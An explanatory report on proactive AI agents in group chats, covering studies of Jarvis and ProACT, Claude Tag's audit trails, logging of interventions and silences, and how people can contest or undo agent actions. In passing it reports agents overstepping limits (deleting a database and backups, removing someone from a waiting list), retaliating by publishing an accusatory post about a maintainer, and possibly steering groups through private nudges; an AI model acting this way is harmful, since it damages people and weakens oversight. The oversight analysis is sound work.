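In the live test, 23 people discussed research papers over Zoom in 14 sessions, each led by a researcher who planted errors. Jarvis decided to intervene 164 times and spoke 134 times. Of the 164 statements, 148 were right, 15 partly right and one wrong. In the parts of the sessions where the screen showed the source, the page and passage were correct in 84 of 87 cases. Jarvis acted on 19 of the 32 accidental mistakes (59%) and 52 of the 84 planted ones (62%), so the result doesn't seem to depend on the researchers'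 choice of errors.

Participants liked seeing the source. On a five-point scale, their rating of how well they could check where an answer came from rose from 2.26 to 4.65, and their trust in the answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74. The order of the conditions was the same in every session, so some of the increase may come from people getting used to the agent. The study also didn't test whether participants would catch an error by looking at the source, because Jarvis's only wrong statement was never spoken aloud.

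Marked passages also don't show the mistakes that Jarvis misses. The live sessions contained 223 errors, questions and gaps to which it could have reacted, and neither the agent nor a participant resolved 49 of them. A group that comes to rely on Jarvis might take its silence as confirmation. Oh and colleagues warn against this, but the interface has no symbol to show that Jarvis hasn't checked something.

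### A reason in the message or on request

ProACT takes the opposite approach and leaves the diagnosis and any rationale out of its messages. Yang and colleagues' scoring encourages this, because the judge counts a message as concise only if it is short and free of "unnecessary explanation or meta-commentary". A message that explained why the agent had spoken up would risk a lower score. With ProACT, Kimi K2.5's share of concise outputs rose from 13% to 96%. However, their paper also calls for transparency in real deployments.

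There is a good argument for keeping explanations brief. In the earlier example of a 200-message chat, ProACT would speak about 82 times, so explaining each message in one sentence would add about 82 sentences. But if the agent gives no reason, the colleagues in the launch channel can't tell whether it noticed a forgotten requirement or merely reacted to the word "launch".

The software could solve much of this by keeping ProACT's diagnosis and displaying it when someone clicks on the message, for example as "forgotten constraint", together with the earlier message that set the requirement. The diagnosis might be wrong, but it determined what the agent did next. If people ask the agent afterwards why it spoke, the model writes a new explanation, which may not match how it made the decision.

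Claude Tag already offers something similar for longer work. Each finished piece ends with a link that anyone in the channel can open to see a full record, including every tool call. The record shows what Claude looked at, but readers may still have to guess why it thought the moment was right for an unprompted remark.

If an agent gives its reasons only on request, many people won't ask for them. In the Jarvis study, eight participants reported looking at the source before the screen displayed it automatically, and 18 reported looking at it afterwards. The best compromise is probably to show the evidence by default and keep the diagnosis one click away. Message 40 could link the words "security review" to the line in the release checklist that requires one. The link would add no words to the message, and the product manager would see at once that the agent had consulted a checklist and had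 no information about the phone call.

### Do labels and reasons change how people judge a message?

A label can inform people that an AI wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written the text, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how far they changed their minds or on how accurate they thought the message was.

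These participants each read a single message, alone. A team that sees the same label every day might learn how often its agent is wrong and adjust. Even so, the result is evidence against relying on an "APP" badge to protect a group from steering. With the badge, people still know whom to question and where to complain.

Labels can also make people look worse. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI earned less trust than those that did not. An employee who lets an agent draft a proposal therefore has a reason to hide it. If the software adds the label automatically, the employee doesn't have to choose between disclosing the agent's role and protecting their reputation.

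Explanations also have a mixed record. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Models were much weaker in 2021, but more fluent explanations could well make this problem worse.

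This is a reason to prefer Jarvis's approach to a stated rationale. A marked passage lets people check the agent's claim against something the agent did not write, instead of judging how plausible the agent sounds. The difference matters less when an agent tells a group that its discussion is going in circles, since no document can settle that. The agent could still link to the three messages that seem to raise the same objection and let people decide whether they do.

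### Interventions only one person can see

Transparency can embarrass people when the agent corrects them in public. One participant in the Jarvis study found it "a little embarrassing" to hear "over and over" that they had misremembered the paper. The embarrassment is probably worse for a junior employee whose boss is listening. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which an agent's private prompts to individuals were more effective and better received than public ones.

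Team Agent's private messages had more varied results. The warning about drifting work was welcome, but the complaint about a sarcastic joke alarmed people. Teams could restrict such messages to a list of members who had agreed to receive them, yet one interviewee complained that, as far as they remembered, nobody on the team had agreed to this. In another team, an engineering lead told the agent in the chat to stop talking, and it replied privately that it would have appreciated hearing this in private. The rest of the team learned of the reply only because the lead, who was impressed, posted a screenshot.

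The main problem with private interventions is that the rest of the group doesn't know about them unless they are told. Suppose the agent in the launch channel privately tells the product manager that April would be safer, and suggests to an engineer that she mention her doubts about March. At the next meeting, both argue for a delay, and the other three take this for two independent opinions. Each message may have been sensible, but nobody in the group can tell that the agent prompted both.

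Claude Tag partly discloses its interventions. Its private suggestion cards carry the label "From Claude, only you can see this", so the recipient knows that the others are unaware of the suggestion. If the recipient accepts, Claude posts a message in the thread that quotes the suggestion and names the person who accepted it. If the recipient declines, the card disappears and Claude posts nothing. This works well when Claude offers to carry out a task, because the group learns of the offer before it sees the result. It works less well when the suggestion influences the recipient's thinking, because they can decline the offer and still bring the idea to the next meeting without the group knowing that Claude suggested it.

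Jarvis has a mode between public and private, in which it raises a virtual hand and speaks only when invited. This lets the group decide whether a correction is worth the embarrassment. Ten of the 23 participants preferred this mode, five preferred an agent that simply spoke, and eight said it depended. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but in the slowest tenth of cases it was more than 50 seconds. Because the pending answer was already on the screen, participants sometimes read it and stated the fact themselves. This avoided embarrassment, but anyone not looking at the screen would have credited the person rather than the agent.

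For private messages, a group could ask for a public record that leaves out their content, such as a weekly count of the agent's suggestions to individuals, with the general subject of each. This would reveal little about anyone in a channel with 1,500 members, but people in a team of five would quickly guess who had received a message about tone. A small group may therefore do better to let its agent offer help in private but raise anything that bears on a shared decision in front of everyone.

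## What should be logged, and who should be able to read it?

A link under message 40 helps the five colleagues while they are still discussing the date. If the launch slips and, two months later, their company wants to know why, it will need the intervention log. The log should record what the agent did, on what evidence and with whose permission, as well as who asked for the action (if anyone did) and what happened afterwards.

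### Who asked for it?

When an engineer tags an agent and asks for a chart, the software can store her name with her message. Nobody asked for message 40, but several people contributed to it. An administrator allowed the agent to post unasked, a colleague may have told it weeks earlier to check plans against the release checklist, and the group's 39 earlier messages prompted it to post. If the log has a single field for the requester, that field will either be empty or contain one of these people's names, chosen more or less arbitrarily.

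Claude Tag can have this problem even when someone did ask. When Claude posts outside the conversation where it received a task, a line under the message shows on whose behalf it posted. According to Anthropic, that is whoever last addressed Claude in the original thread. So if Jordan asks for an announcement and Sam then tells Claude to fix a typo, the line would presumably show Sam's name.

Claude has its own accounts partly because several people may direct the same agent. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that when three engineers and a product manager all do so, no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to use. A connected tool such as GitHub, where programmers keep their code, therefore records Claude's actions under Claude's account, so no colleague is blamed for them. Borah (2026) points out in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* that this shows who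 acted but not who authorised the action. However, with a member's consent, Claude can use that member's own connection to a tool, and Anthropic notes that the work is then recorded under the member's name. Anyone who searches the tool's log only for Claude's account will miss that work.

A routine is a job that Claude repeats on a schedule or whenever a certain event occurs. Over time, the name of the person who created it can become a poor guide to who is responsible for its posts. Pluto Security, a security company that tested Claude Tag in July 2026, found that any member could set up a routine with a single request, without approval, and that other members could then edit it. The company also warns that a routine continues after its creator has left the organisation, unless someone removes that person from the channel.

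A better log would record who last changed the setting that allows unasked posts, which standing instruction was in force and who wrote it, and which messages triggered the agent.

### A full record of message 40

For the launch channel, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 January, 10:42, after message 39 |
| Scope | Launch channel, five members, no guests |
| Request | None. An administrator enabled unasked posts on 2 November. An engineer told the agent on 9 November to check plans against the release checklist |
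| Evidence | Message 12 (proposes the second Tuesday in March), message 39 (agrees), checklist line requiring a security review, calendar search with no result |
| Diagnosed problem | Forgotten constraint |
| Alternatives considered | Stay silent; ask the product manager privately |
| Action | Posted message 40, visible to the whole channel |
| Permission used | Read the shared calendar and post unasked, both under the agent's own account |
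| Version | Exact model version; sixth revision of the channel's instructions |
| Later challenge | 10:55, product manager: "I arranged the review by phone this morning" |

With this record, somebody can find the mistake within a minute. The agent found no calendar entry but told the group that nobody had booked the review, which is a stronger claim. The model had correctly identified the requirement, so nobody needs to change the checklist or remove the agent's calendar access. The engineer could amend the instruction so that the agent asks whether someone has booked a review. Without the evidence field, the same complaint might lead an administrator to switch the agent off.

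The log has to include the exact messages that prompted the agent to act, because they may be hard to find later. Borah, who works for the security vendor Akto, warns that an agent may act on a buried chat message or a comment inside a document, and that teams often can't reconstruct why it acted.

The entry for alternatives is the easiest to get wrong. It should list only options the software generated before the agent acted, not ones the model writes later when somebody asks.

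### Should the log include silences?

An agent can influence a discussion by leaving things out. Suppose the launch agent mentions the missing review when the group leans towards March, but says nothing about a supplier's price rise when somebody proposes April. A log of its messages would contain only the helpful reminder about the review. A reader would have to know that the agent had seen the price rise and kept quiet to notice the imbalance. They would need many more such cases before concluding that it was steering the group.

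Logging the agent's decisions to stay silent takes little storage space. If a busy team writes 200 messages a day and the agent makes a decision after each one, it makes $200 \times 250 = 50{,}000$ decisions over 250 working days, nearly all of them to stay silent. At one kilobyte per record, the log would take up 50 megabytes a year. Even if each record also included the previous 100 messages, at about 200 bytes each, the total would be about one gigabyte.

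Reading 50,000 records at one minute each would take more than 800 hours. A reviewer could instead check 300 silences drawn at random, which would take five hours. If 1% of silences were objectionable, the chance of finding none in the sample would be $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$, so finding none would make a rate of 1% or more unlikely. But a rate just below 1% would still mean several hundred objectionable silences a year, and these may include the important ones.

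It would be more efficient to start by logging the cases where the agent detected a problem but didn't send a message. ProACT already produces this information because it first identifies a breakdown and then decides separately whether it warrants a message. A log could keep these cases in full, along with a small random sample of the other times the agent sent no message, to catch problems it failed to detect.

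Anthropic grades Claude's choices about when to speak partly on how useful a comment would be, how confident Claude is, and whether a person is better placed to respond. These criteria could serve as log fields. A record such as "useful, confident, product manager better placed" would be short, and a colleague could disagree with it.

A product also needs to record when the agent wasn't reading. According to Anthropic, Claude stops following a channel after about 100 top-level messages without a post from Claude. If Claude never posted in the launch channel, the log would record its silence about 100 times and then stop. An entry showing that Claude had stopped following the channel would be more useful than the 100 before it, since colleagues might otherwise assume that the agent had read their plan and found nothing wrong.

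Anthropic says that Claude notes in a channel's memory whether people act on its unprompted replies, and replies less in channels where people ignore them. These notes explain some of Claude's later silences. They could also show that Claude has become quieter for three people who find it useful because two others never respond to it.

### Claude Tag's audit trails

Claude Tag has several separate records rather than a single intervention log, according to its documentation as of early December 2026. In the table, an owner is an administrator with the fullest rights over a customer's Claude account.

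| Trail | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work | Routines and the member who created each | Owners; members can ask Claude for their own channel's list |
| Memory | Notes that Claude has saved for a channel or workspace | Owners can open the files; members can ask Claude |
| Network events | Claude's requests to outside services, including blocked ones | Owners |
| Session transcripts | Messages, replies, and tool calls with their results | Reviewers with access to the Compliance API, on the Enterprise plan only |
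| Connected tools' own logs | Actions under Claude's account in that tool | Whoever may read that tool's logs |

A company's reviewers, or their software, can retrieve records from Anthropic through the Compliance API. Members can read the Slack threads in which Claude works and open the link at the end of each longer task. Short unprompted replies don't include this link.

Pluto Security published one real network record, from a test in which Claude tried to reach a website that the administrators had not allowed. The record lists the time, the website, the decision to block the request, the reason ("policy"), and identifiers for the agent and the session. It also names the Slack user whose request led to the attempt and identifies the exact thread, which makes it easy to trace a requested action to the person who asked for it. It has no field for a diagnosed problem or for alternatives,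 because it was designed to document network traffic, not to explain why an agent spoke.

### Anthropic's promise of a complete log

When Anthropic launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026, it told customers that administrators could view "a log of everything that @Claude has done" and see who had requested each task. A day later, the article on agent identity claimed more narrowly that the system recorded every routine, every memory change and every network call made with the agent's credentials. Anthropic's *What is Claude Tag?*, a help article from the same summer, described a page listing every scheduled and one-time task.

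By 14 July, Anthropic's documentation for administrators contradicted the launch announcement. *Review what Claude Tag has done* stated that "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked" and directed administrators to the other trails. The sentence was still there on 3 December.

Access to transcripts has improved since late August, when Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion* stated that the Compliance API did not list Claude Tag sessions. Enterprise customers can now list them and read what Claude received, what it replied and which tools it used. A reviewer could piece together much of what the announcement promised by reading one session at a time, but customers on the Team plan can't do this.

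The discrepancy can mislead people who base their oversight plans on the announcement. Borah wrote in August, seven weeks after the launch, that Anthropic's log ties each task to a requester and that companies need only match it with the logs of their other tools. According to the documentation, no such log existed.

### When the logged reason is not the real one

Even a complete record could be wrong about why the agent spoke. A model wrote the entry "forgotten constraint", and it might have written the same words if the confident tone of message 39 had prompted it to speak. Storing ProACT's diagnosis when it is made avoids relying on an explanation invented afterwards, but it doesn't show what led the model to that diagnosis.

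An investigator can test a logged reason by running the decision again, using the same model, settings and 39 messages but removing the release checklist. If the agent warns about the security review just as often, the checklist probably wasn't the reason. Models can respond differently each time, so the investigator would have to run the decision repeatedly, perhaps 20 times with the checklist and 20 times without it. The test requires the exact inputs and model version, so it becomes impossible once the provider retires that model.

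Claude Tag's records would make this test difficult. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the transcripts leave out images and the model's thinking (the text it writes while working towards an answer). The fields listed for Claude Tag also don't include which model wrote each reply, although the fields for sessions on users' own computers do.

### When entries are missing

A missing entry in a log does not prove that nothing happened. Anthropic calls the export of network events "best effort" and warns that a request can go through without appearing in it. Pluto Security had Claude create an issue on GitHub and found no trace of it in the export for that hour or the hours around it. At the time, the export left out all traffic from Git, the system for managing code, and from MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so it also missed a routine that posted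 in Slack by itself.

Pluto's testers couldn't find out who had created that routine either, because the details they saw included its schedule and instructions but no name. According to Anthropic's documentation from mid-July onwards, those details do include the creator's name, so this problem may have been short-lived.

The transcripts have gaps that particularly affect unasked work. Each session belongs either to a user or to the agent, and Anthropic notes that filtering the list by user leaves out the agent's sessions, including Claude Tag's. The field for the person who started a session can also be empty. Someone who searches for everything Claude did for Priya could therefore miss the investigation that Claude began after reading her message. The interface also cuts off tool inputs and results after 10,000 bytes unless the reviewer asks for more.

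Some deletions are not logged. When an owner removes a channel from Claude Tag's settings, the company's audit log records it. But according to Anthropic, the log has no entry when transcripts are lost because someone deleted the channel in Slack, or when Claude Tag automatically deletes a session after a long period of inactivity. A reviewer who finds nothing for a given day may not be able to tell whether the agent was idle or its record was deleted.

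One remedy is to number the records and include in each a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that removing or changing a record later breaks the chain. Anthropic already offers a similar log that customers can verify. *Access Transparency* describes a signed record of access to customers' prompts and responses, to which the system can only add entries. The document covers content sent through Anthropic's programming interface and its coding tool Claude Code, and does not mention Claude Tag. A chain of records can't reveal an action that the software never recorded.

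### Who can open the log

The people most affected by an intervention usually have the least access to its record. In the launch channel, the product manager could read the thread and ask Claude what routines it runs there and what it remembers, but she could not open the network events or retrieve the transcript. If Claude had privately suggested to an engineer that he raise his doubts, she would have had no way to find out.

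Asking the agent about its records is also a weaker check than reading them, because the answer comes from the model whose behaviour is in question and can be incomplete. An owner can check the answer against the memory files, but ordinary members have to trust it.

Administrators also have difficulty reading transcripts. According to Anthropic, Claude Tag has no page that displays the individual messages people send to Claude, so administrators need the Compliance API and someone who can use it. Someone must also have the job of reading the transcripts. In a course for companies adopting its products, Anthropic warns that "a record no one reviews isn't actually a control" and recommends sending the records to a security team that already reviews such material. That team may be good at spotting a stolen password, but it will rarely know whether message 40 was fair to the engineer who wanted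 April. The engineer would know whether it was fair, provided the company let him see the record.

### A log of the agent is also a log of colleagues

A log has to include what people said before an agent spoke, so that readers can tell why it spoke. Claude Tag's transcripts contain the messages Claude received and who sent them, the files people attached, and whatever Claude found in Slack searches or connected tools. Messages from guests are included too, and Anthropic holds them as the customer's data.

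If someone edits a message that Claude has read, the transcript keeps both versions. It also keeps replies that people delete from Slack. An employee who posts a colleague's salary by mistake and deletes it a minute later removes it from the team's view, but it stays in the transcript. Anthropic offers no control that deletes the transcript of a single thread.

An agent affects people even if it never speaks, because it has to read their messages to decide whether to speak. If the log recorded the full context each time the agent stayed silent, it would become a second copy of the channel. Team Agent's users were already moving sensitive conversations elsewhere because an agent was present, and a permanent copy would give them another reason to.

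Deleting records early is the simplest protection. By default, Claude Tag keeps its transcripts until someone does something that deletes them, such as removing the channel. Owners on the Enterprise plan can have sessions deleted automatically after 30 to 36,500 days (about a hundred years) without activity. They can't exempt a channel or a person, and members receive no notice. OpenAI's compliance log platform for business customers keeps data for 30 days, after which companies have only what they have downloaded.

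A 30-day retention period would be too short for the launch channel. The record of message 40 from 12 January would disappear on 11 February, four weeks before the planned launch, so nobody could consult it in March to find out what went wrong. A company could delete the text of the messages after 30 days but keep the time, action, permission and version for a year. If somebody disputed an intervention, the company could keep the full record until the dispute ended. Legal duties to keep or delete records may limit these options.

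Redaction further reduces the loss of privacy. A log can refer to messages by number and leave their text in Slack, so that deleting a message there leaves no copy in the log. But a person whose message misled the agent could then delete the evidence. A stricter option, according to LangWatch, a product for monitoring AI systems, is for a company to drop what users write, what the model replies and the system's instructions before anything is stored. The remaining log would show that the agent acted, but would rarely contain enough to judge whether it should have.

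When an administrator opens a member's session, LangWatch also displays a banner throughout and adds an entry to a log that the member can read. In a group, everyone whose messages appear in a transcript would need to see that entry. An administrator could still look up what someone said about their manager, but would know that the person could find out.

The view for members could be narrower still. For message 40, the whole channel could see every field in the table above, because everyone there can already open the messages and files used as evidence. If the agent had also used a document that only the product manager may read, the others could see that it used a restricted source and ask her about it. For private messages, the recipient could see the full record and everyone else only a weekly count. Administrators would need the full text only when somebody disputes an intervention or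 reports a security problem. For the rest of their work, they could use times, actions and permissions.

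## How can a participant challenge an intervention and have it corrected?

The log of message 40 ends with the product manager's objection, made 13 minutes after the agent posted, that she had already arranged the review by phone. Recording her objection doesn't correct anything. If the agent also moved a meeting to make time for the review, the meeting stays at the new time until somebody moves it back, and the agent may raise the same false alarm next week.

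### From appeals to replies in a chat

Contestability began as an idea about automated decisions that affect individuals. In 2017, Hirsch and colleagues described software that evaluated psychotherapists' work. According to *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), Hirsch's team wanted the therapists to be able to correct the software's errors and record their disagreement, in case somebody used its output "as a blunt assessment tool". *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) argued that developers must provide for such challenges at every stage of a system's life, and that an appeals process added at the end would not protect people properly.

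Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Most described something like an appeal against a human official's decision, in which a person learns of the decision, receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new decision. The submissions differed on who should carry out the review, and none explained in detail how a person would request one.

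Alfrink and colleagues combined the proposals in this literature into a design framework. They define contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle". *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes this definition and adds that nobody had validated the framework and that practitioners lacked examples to follow. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) still called contestability the "emerging counterpart" of explainability.

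Most of this work concerns formal decisions, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, which goes to one person and stands until the bank changes it. Message 40 goes to five people, who start changing their minds and making arrangements within minutes, so the group may have settled on April before a week-long review ends. The product manager also has to contradict the agent in front of four colleagues, some of whom may have just agreed with it. And an intervention can be objectionable without containing anything false, for example if it cuts off an engineer who was about to make a good point.

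Software that advises doctors on treatment is closer to a group agent. Mulligan's *Shaping Our Tools* argues that contestability keeps professionals actively engaged with such a system better than current laws and professional standards do. People who expect to challenge an agent's advice have a reason to think about it first.

People also correct mistakes in ordinary conversation, a process researchers call repair. They have found that people prefer to let whoever caused the trouble fix it. In the launch channel, the product manager could mention the phone call in one line and the agent could withdraw its claim. This works for remarks, but as Wang and colleagues point out in their analysis of agent failures, an agent may have taken an action that a remark cannot undo.

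### The meeting that moved

Suppose the agent is also allowed to edit the shared calendar. One minute after message 40, it moves a meeting from 14 to 21 January. The five colleagues and an outside supplier were going to settle the launch plan at that meeting. The product manager has to notice the move, dispute it, and get an answer or a review from a person. Somebody then has to undo the effects, and the correction has to last.

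The error is hard to notice because message 40 doesn't mention the meeting, and the supplier, who isn't in the channel, sees only a new time in the calendar. In 152 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. The incidents come from public reports, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. Here, the agent could avoid it by announcing the move in the channel with an undo link. It could do better by announcing the move an hour before making it, because the product manager's objection would then arrive in time and the supplier would never see a changed time.

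### Objecting without a scene

Correcting software should be less awkward than correcting a colleague. One Team Agent user told Qadri and colleagues that people patiently explain things to a junior team member but expect an agent to be useful straight away. However, the agent's developers had instructed it to be friendly and social, which brought some of the awkwardness back. The agent replied privately to the engineering lead who had told it to stop talking, and a colleague who saw a screenshot of the reply concluded, "It has a feeling."

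The reply did no obvious harm in that team. But if everyone complied, members would correct the agent in private and their colleagues would go on believing its mistakes. A new employee might also take such a message as a reprimand and not object again. An agent should accept a correction in the place where it made the mistake, without commenting on the challenger's manners.

An agent can respond to a challenge by publicly attacking the person who made it. Wang and colleagues report that a coding agent built on OpenClaw submitted code to a software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

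Team Agent's offers of meetings put a subtler pressure on people, because somebody had to turn each one down. If an offer lapsed unless somebody accepted it, people could decline by doing nothing. But if an agent moves the meeting before asking, the product manager has to ask for the old time back, and by then five other people may have accepted the new one even though none of them wanted the change.

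A small menu under each intervention would also help, with choices such as "wrong", "bad moment" and "undo". The product manager could object with one click and explain later if asked.

### "Sure" is not an answer

Another Team Agent user described asking it to stop responding so much. It replied "Sure", but the user didn't know where in its memory anything had changed. Qadri and colleagues quote this to show how opaque the agent was to its users. The user couldn't tell whether the agent had saved a rule, whether the rule applied to the whole team, or whether it would still apply the next day. A useful answer would have been: "I will post unasked at most twice a day in this channel. Any member can change this limit here."

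An agent also has to be able to disagree. If it gives in to every complaint, a member can remove an accurate warning by objecting to it. Suppose the product manager's phone call was about a different product. The agent should reply that the security team's ticket system still shows no review for this launch, and link to the system. ProACT's messages would make this exchange difficult because they contain no reason that a member could dispute.

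Most challenges wouldn't need a human reviewer. The product manager can settle hers by forwarding the security team's confirmation. But suppose the engineer who favours March complains that for the past two months the agent has raised only the risks of going early. Someone has to read the log and judge whether this is true. Many of the Australian submissions called for an independent reviewer, which here would rule out the administrator who configured the agent, but a lead from another team could do it. Some submissions also warned that human reviewers get tired, become complacent and have biases of their own. Almada suggested using a trusted outside algorithm for some reviews, and a second model could probably check simple factual disputes within seconds.

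### Undoing what the agent did

When Team Agent made a series of edits to a shared document, its users had no easy way to find and reverse them all. Qadri and colleagues blame the office software, whose designers assumed the people making changes could recognise and undo their own mistakes. Many document editors can restore an earlier version, but this also removes everything people have written since.

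A better rollback would reverse only the agent's edits. The software would save the text before and after each edit, then undo the edits starting with the most recent. It would restore the old wording wherever a passage still read as the agent had left it, and ask someone to check any passage that a person had since changed. For example, if the agent changed the launch date in 12 places and colleagues later rewrote three of them, the software would restore nine and list the other three for somebody to check.

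The moved meeting is harder to put right, because some of the effects are outside the calendar.

| Effect | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|
| Message 40 claims that nobody has booked the review | A correction attached to the message, so that latecomers see both |
| The meeting is on 21 January | The old time, if everyone is still free |
| Six people have received a notice of the move | A second notice that explains the first |
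| The supplier has promised 14 January to another customer | A phone call from one of the colleagues |
| Two colleagues now prefer April | News of the booked review, which may not change their minds back |

An undo button can't fix the last two. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed someone from a waiting list while testing what a booking system could do. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. Another agent deleted a company's database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues conclude that people can undo an action only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to reverse it. For the meeting, the agent would have to keep 14 January reserved in everyone's calendar until a colleague confirms the move. It would have to do this before anyone knows that it has made a mistake.

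### Making the correction last

The agent will make the same mistake again unless it learns that people sometimes schedule reviews by phone. It therefore has to store the correction, and what it stores has to cover the right people and situations. Even a corrected error can return. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claim, but it reappeared after three days.

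Researchers published several designs for shared agent memory in autumn 2026 that indicate how a correction might be misapplied. In *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a model decides whether each lesson applies to everyone, to one user, to one agent, or to one user's dealings with one agent. If it filed the product manager's correction under her name alone, the agent could raise the same false alarm when an engineer books the next review by phone. If it applied the lesson to everyone, the agent might hold back warnings in teams that always use the calendar. The correction should apply to the launch channel, but none of the four options allows that unless the channel has its own agent. The design sensibly lets the model delete a lesson only if later experience disproves it, and requires the model to give a reason.

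An agent can also store a correction but attribute it to the wrong person. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve groups, includes a case in which three people react to a video. One memory system matched all three reactions to the right people, and another matched none. In the launch channel, such an error could lead the agent to record an engineer as the person who booked the review and send her the security team's questions.

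The design in *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) separates team memories from individual ones. When the two conflict, it treats the team's version as authoritative and revises the individual's. This makes sense for decisions the team made together, but only the product manager knew about the phone call. If the agent had filed "no review booked" as a team memory, its false claim might have overridden her correction. The system keeps the original wording beside the revision, so somebody could at least find out what she had said.

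Sometimes the group needs to change a rule as well as a single result. Lyons and colleagues give the example of "robo-debt", an automated system that the Australian government used for four years to claim money back from welfare recipients. Some people appealed to a tribunal and had their debts overturned, but the government kept using the system until a class action forced it to concede that the system was unlawful. Meanwhile, many people who never appealed had to deal with the demands. Similarly, a team could delete Team Agent's mistaken comments every morning without changing the agent's assumption that every file is current. If members could see one another's challenges, they would notice that they were all correcting the same fault.

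### When members disagree about a correction

Suppose an engineer replies that the phone call doesn't count because the security team accepts only bookings made by ticket. Two members then disagree about whether the agent was wrong. One Team Agent user compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Those people can also give it contradictory corrections.

An agent shouldn't settle a factual dispute by siding with the more senior person. Seniority may be a reasonable way to choose between conflicting instructions. Yang and colleagues built 1,298 test scenarios with two to ten users, in which the model is told to follow whoever has higher authority when requests conflict. But the product manager's rank doesn't determine whether the security team accepts phone bookings. The agent should mark its message as disputed, put the meeting back on 14 January for now, and suggest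 asking the security team.

Memory systems can also make one person responsible for a fact. *AIM* (2026), a framework for agents with several users, records the user who created each shared memory as its owner, so colleagues know whom to ask about an old entry. But other team members should be able to change it too, because an outdated note could mislead everyone while its owner is away.

Members can disagree about how often the agent should speak without any of them being wrong. If two colleagues want fewer reminders and three want to keep them, the agent can't satisfy everyone by posting to the whole channel. It could send minor reminders privately to the three and post only urgent ones in the channel, but the other two wouldn't see the private messages. Otherwise the group has to choose a common setting, and the agent should show who last changed it.

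### Who will speak up?

Many people don't challenge a decision even when they have lost something. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about the removal of content and accounts, and 245 of them had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how to appeal, and others didn't expect a reply. A colleague who is mildly annoyed by an agent's intervention has even less reason to challenge it.

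Team Agent's users often worked around it instead of challenging it. One began to ignore the agent early on after learning "not to trust it", and others moved conversations elsewhere. An administrator who counted only complaints would have missed both reactions.

Junior members may be the least likely to object, especially if their manager introduced the agent. People who don't dare correct their manager may also hesitate to correct an agent that has just supported the manager's plan. But "the agent has the wrong date" is easier to say than "you have the wrong date", so an agent could give a junior employee a polite way to disagree.

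Anonymous challenges would help with some complaints. Members could privately report that the agent posts too often, and the channel would show only the number of reports. But the product manager can't object anonymously, since only she knew about the phone call. In a team of five, people can often guess who complained. The software would also have to limit each member to one report per intervention, so that one person couldn't make a complaint look like the majority view.

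Requiring several reports before the agent reacts would prevent one irritable colleague from controlling it, but could also leave other members' complaints unanswered. Suppose an intervention bothers three members, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$, but the chance of at least two is only about 10%. For small teams, it would be better if a single report prompted the agent to explain itself or ask the group, and more reports were needed to change its behaviour towards everyone.

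### Matching the effort to the stakes

An agent that people must constantly check and correct may take up more of their time than it saves. One Team Agent user already felt the need to "watch its every action". In the Australian consultation, a research group at the University of New South Wales raised a similar concern about formal decisions, asking whether a flurry of objections would block decision-making altogether. In a chat where ProACT posts about 82 times in 200 messages, discussing each post for half a minute would take five colleagues almost three and a half hours of combined working time.

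The best reply to this objection is that the group can put more effort into the interventions that could do more damage. Let $e$ be the chance that an intervention is wrong, $R$ the time people would lose if it was, and $c$ the time it takes to ask someone for approval first. Asking saves time on average if

$$c < eR.$$

If moving a meeting by mistake wastes five minutes for each of six people, the total loss $R$ is 30 minutes. With a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is 90 seconds. Asking the product manager to click "yes" takes perhaps ten seconds, so the agent should ask first. An unneeded emoji takes someone ten seconds to remove, so at the same error rate the expected loss is half a second, and an undo option is enough.

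The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of $R$. Team Agent's emoji looked harmless, but because of it, somebody didn't get help from their colleagues. A new team also doesn't know $e$ and should start with a pessimistic guess. Not every action can require approval, because people who have to approve dozens of actions a day stop reading them. Wang and colleagues warn that such a checkpoint can turn into a "rubber stamp".

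The objection weakens over time if corrections last. A false alarm that distracts five people for 30 seconds each week takes up two and a half minutes of their combined time. If the product manager spends one minute on a lasting correction, the team recovers that minute the first time it prevents the alarm. If she has to repeat the correction every week, she is doing the agent's work, and her colleagues will have good reason to question keeping the agent.

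## How can a group silence or remove an agent?

Suppose the product manager has corrected the agent three times and now wants to restrict it. The right control depends on what bothers her. If the agent posts too often, she can have it post less. If it keeps interrupting one discussion, muting it in that thread is enough. If she doesn't want it to read the channel, the group has to remove it, because an agent that doesn't post may still read every message. If it moves meetings, somebody has to revoke its calendar access, because it may still be able to use that access from other channels. If a planned channel about redundancies should never have an agent, somebody has to keep it out from the start, because removing it later may not erase what it has stored.

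### Turning an agent down

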